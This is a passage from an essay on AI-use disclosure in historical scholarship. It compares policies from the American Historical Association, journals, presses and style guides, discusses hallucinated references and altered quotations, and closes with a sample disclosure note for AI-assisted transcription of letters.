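Disclosure can also help other people repeat the work, within limits. Early American Studies' *EAS AI Policy* (2026) requires authors to give enough detail for readers to reproduce or assess what the AI did, where feasible, and to acknowledge where exact reproduction is impossible. Exact reproduction is often impossible because the same prompt can produce different answers and companies retire old models. This hardly matters for many historical claims. Anyone who doubts that Chabot drew the 1808 sketchbook can read his diary without running GPT-6.2 Astra again. The software matters much more when its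 output is the evidence. In *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report*, Everett (2026) quotes a journal editor's example of researchers who trained a system to judge how much time passes in a few pages of a novel, then ran it on thousands of novels. A reader would need both the system and the novels to test that result.

Disclosing the use of AI does not make a claim true. John Benjamins, an academic publisher, warns authors in its *AI Policy* (2026) that faking results or misattributing sources remains unethical whatever they disclose. Steven Rosenbaum disclosed in his book's acknowledgements that he had used ChatGPT and Claude, but 26 quotations in the book still failed verification.

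A more specific note might have helped his editors. Suppose the book had exactly 400 quotations, a model had edited 100 of them, and all 26 bad ones were among those 100. An editor who knew which quotations the model had edited could check ten of them at random and have about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. Without that information, the editor would have to check 43 of the 400 for roughly the same chance.

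### The American Historical Association's principles

The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) covers students and their teachers. It describes blanket bans on AI as neither practical nor enforceable. It calls for every syllabus to state when students may use AI, and for students to cite AI-generated material in any format. Teachers could add an AI-use section to each assignment so that students get used to disclosing their use honestly, without fear of a penalty. Teachers should also disclose their own use.

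The principles end with a sample table of twelve tasks, which the committee offers as a starting point for discussion. These seven are the most relevant to invented detail.

| What the student asks AI to do, or does with its output | Acceptable? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a starter bibliography | Yes | No citation needed, but only if the student checks each reference and searches elsewhere too |
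| Fix the format of footnotes | Yes | No citation needed |
| Sharpen the language of an essay | Yes | No citation needed if the AI changes only grammar and syntax |
| Add points to an essay | Yes | The student cites the AI, checks the facts and uses their own words |
| Produce a historical image | Yes | The student labels it, explains how they made it and keeps it in the classroom |
| Copy an AI summary of a book without reading the book | Never | |
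| Footnote an AI reference without checking the original | Never | |

The two rows on references sensibly distinguish starter bibliographies from footnotes. A false title in a starter bibliography leads to a failed search, but one in a footnote presents a nonexistent source as evidence. Disclosure would not excuse the footnote, since the table makes no exception for students who admit that they didn't check.

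The row on formatting in the Association's table is too lenient, because the false references in the retracted *PNAS* commentary came from a request for formatting. The Society for Science adapts the table in *Use of Generative AI to Support a Research Project*, a chart for entrants to a science competition, and fixes this by requiring students to verify every citation after AI has formatted it. The Society also bans AI starter bibliographies. A ban is easier to enforce, but it penalises students who would have checked every title.

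Some of what the principles say about AI is wrong or out of date. They attribute hallucination to a preference for speed over accuracy, but research points to rare facts and to scoring that rewards guessing. They also state that AI cannot surprise historians with unpublished materials, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since led Humphries to Chabot's diary. These problems don't weaken the rule about checking footnotes.

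The principles do not cover research and publication. In 2025 the Association set up a separate committee, chaired by William G. Thomas III of Montana State University, to propose guidelines or professional standards for these areas within a two-year term. The web page for the American Historical Association's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications* lists the members and the task but no report, so the committee has apparently not reported yet. Flores, in *New Publication*, announces that the working group he co-chaired for the Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents scholars of language and literature, has already published its framework for research.

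### What journals and presses require

For now, historians have to follow the rules of each journal or press, and these differ a good deal. The *Article Submission* page of the American Historical Review, the American Historical Association's own journal, does not mention AI, though its publisher or another source may have rules.

The table below compares the policies of three history journals (Early American Studies, The Journal of African History and History Studies) with three related policies: the American Journal of Archaeology's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Edinburgh University Press' *AI Policy* and the Open Library of Humanities' *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), which applies to more than 30 journals.

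| Journal or press | What authors must declare | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Early American Studies | Any use except basic aids such as spelling checkers, with tools, prompts, purpose and stage | Submission form, and a citation at each point of use |
| The Journal of African History | Any use, with a full description | Captions for images, acknowledgements for text |
| History Studies | Any use of generative AI, with version, purpose and manner | Preferably the methods section or acknowledgements |
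| American Journal of Archaeology | Use in research, such as processing data | At submission, and in a footnote |
| Edinburgh University Press | Any use, with model, date and reasons | Disclosure form and acknowledgements, sometimes an appendix |
| Open Library of Humanities | Only "substantial and known" uses | Manuscript and submission system, plus captions for quoted output |

Where a disclosure appears affects who can use it. Authors in *The Journal of African History* add their acknowledgements after acceptance and have only 150 words. Referees may therefore never see a declaration there, and a full description of the process may not fit. *Early American Studies* requires a citation at the point of use, so readers know which sentence to check. American Archivist (2024) prefers a statement at the beginning of the article, where everyone will see it, but describes its norms as "not strictly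 enforced".

The MHRA (Modern Humanities Research Association), which publishes a widely used British style guide, goes beyond requiring disclosure and bars AI-generated text and images from its books and journals. It permits some assistance, such as checking grammar or sorting data, but not correcting or cleaning data. Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to correct the transcription of a merchant's daybook. If the daybook counts as data, an MHRA author could not have done this. *Early American Studies* would discourage it but allow it with disclosure.

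An author can comply fully with a disclosure policy and still leave out what a historian most needs. The Open Library of Humanities gives authors a sample declaration about asking GPT-4o how often Charles Dickens mentions poverty across his complete works. It includes the model, date, prompt and purpose, and the author accepts responsibility. It does not include which texts the model had, if any, or whether anyone counted the mentions independently. The imaginary author is demonstrating what the model can do, but a historian who used the same format to support a claim about Dickens would leave out the evidence for that claim.

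Style guides mainly cover AI text that an author quotes or adapts. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* tells authors to credit the tool in the sentence or in a note, and to mention any substantial editing. The note can include the prompt and the date. According to a library guide from Okanagan College, Chicago treats AI conversations like personal communications and normally leaves them out of the bibliography.

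Such a note shows where the words came from, but it can't support a claim about the past. The University of Göttingen's *AI Disclosure for Humanities Research* passes on the MLA Style Center's advice that writers should open the source an AI tool points them to, read it, and cite it directly. If a chatbot correctly quotes Eastman Johnson's letter of 5 July, the footnote should cite the letter.

The most useful advice for archival work comes from the University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The committee, chaired by Margaret O'Mara, sees a clear ethical obligation to acknowledge any use of AI. It wants scholars who publish transcriptions to explain how they made them, how far they checked them, what error rate they found, and which features of the original the transcription omits. It also wants scholars who search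 an archive with AI to describe the search and name the models.

The committee also advises researchers against using AI to translate from languages they cannot read, because they could not check the translation. The MHRA permits AI translations of short quotations if the author marks them as such, and recommends that a specialist check them where possible.

### Labels and disclaimers

Rules for images usually require a label. The Open Library of Humanities wants the model, date and prompts in the caption, along with a statement that the author accepts responsibility. Viewers still can't tell from these details which parts of the picture rest on evidence. In an AI picture of Fort St. Joseph, the buildings might come from Chabot's sketch and the soldiers in front of them might be invented, and a good caption would explain that. The MHRA allows authors to tidy a poor scan of a photograph but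 not to ask AI for a similar picture, "since the result will be an invention".

Captions also get lost when people copy images, which supports the American Historical Association's advice to keep AI images in the classroom. A label inside the picture would last longer. Similarly, if a teacher has a model write a practice letter dated 1863, the words "invented for this class" belong on the letter itself, since a student may later find it without the syllabus.

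Archival assistants often need a different warning from the standing notice that AI can make mistakes. That notice probably changes little, since even a lesson on hallucination hardly changed how Li and colleagues' students looked for sources.

A warning specific to the question would give users something to act on, whereas they could easily ignore a general remark about accuracy. For example, if someone had asked the European Parliament's Archibot in 2025 about the mad cow disease inquiry, a warning that the inquiry fell in a gap in Archibot's coverage would have given them a reason to look elsewhere.

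### The case against detailed disclosure

Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki surveyed digital humanists, who study culture with computational methods, and found that they consider it important to disclose their use of AI but seldom do so. Respondents also disagreed about which uses most need disclosure and how to disclose them. Historians outside this field may well disclose even less, because they have less practice in documenting software, but the survey did not cover them.

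Some of the best objections come from editors whom the Open Library of Humanities consulted about its policy in 2025. Nine of its 34 journals replied in the first round and six in the second, so these views come from a minority. One respondent told Everett that people now use AI so constantly that reporting it would soon be like reporting every Google search, and that a Google search now involves AI too. Authors may not know that a program they use contains it. Another respondent suggested that everyone declare they had *not* used generative AI, but few authors could truthfully sign such a declaration, for the same reason.

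Public declarations may also stigmatise people. The Open Library of Humanities exempts minor uses partly because some disabled authors depend on AI for dictation or writing, and a published statement could expose them to discrimination. If readers distrust work that mentions AI, a careful author who lists every use will look worse than one who lists none. Authors who don't disclose their use are also unlikely to face consequences. *Early American Studies* may withdraw an article over undisclosed use, but one of the editors Everett quotes expects most investigations to be "highly inconclusive", because AI detectors are unreliable.

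Supporters of disclosure can reduce the burden without losing the information. Edinburgh University Press requires authors to keep records of their AI use and how they verified the output, but asks for an appendix only for extensive use. An author can publish a short note and provide the records if somebody questions a passage. Stigma is harder to prevent, but a note that describes the checks at least gives readers a reason to trust the work.

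The remaining problem is deciding which uses of AI to disclose. Requiring disclosure only of "substantial" use works poorly for historians, because a small change can do serious damage. The University of Göttingen gives the example of a correction tool that changes a name in a handwritten diary. Rosenbaum believes that AI altered some of his quotations during editing, a use that many policies treat as minor.

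A better test for disclosure is whether the AI could have changed the evidence. Authors would disclose any use of AI, however small, that involved a quotation, transcription, translation, date or reference, as well as any AI analysis on which an argument depends. They would not have to report ordinary searches or help with their own prose, as long as they checked the quotations afterwards. The test does not cover AI's influence on an author's ideas, which a teacher or editor may have separate reasons to ask about.

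### A sample note

The note below is for a hypothetical article based on Eastman Johnson's letters. It includes a check for missing lines because Sanjurjo found that omission was his model's typical error. The author also states what was not checked, so that another historian knows where to begin checking.

> On 16 and 17 November 2026 I used Claude Fable 5.2 to transcribe 40 letters held at the Beinecke Library from my own photographs. I asked the model to keep the original spelling and mark any words it could not read. I checked every quotation, name and date in this article against the photographs. I also checked ten whole transcriptions against the letters for omissions, and restored two missing lines and corrected one wrong name. I did not check the other 30 in full. I did not use AI to find sources or to write or edit the article. The footnotes cite the letters themselves. I have kept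 the prompts and the uncorrected transcriptions and will send them to anyone who asks. I am responsible for any remaining errors.
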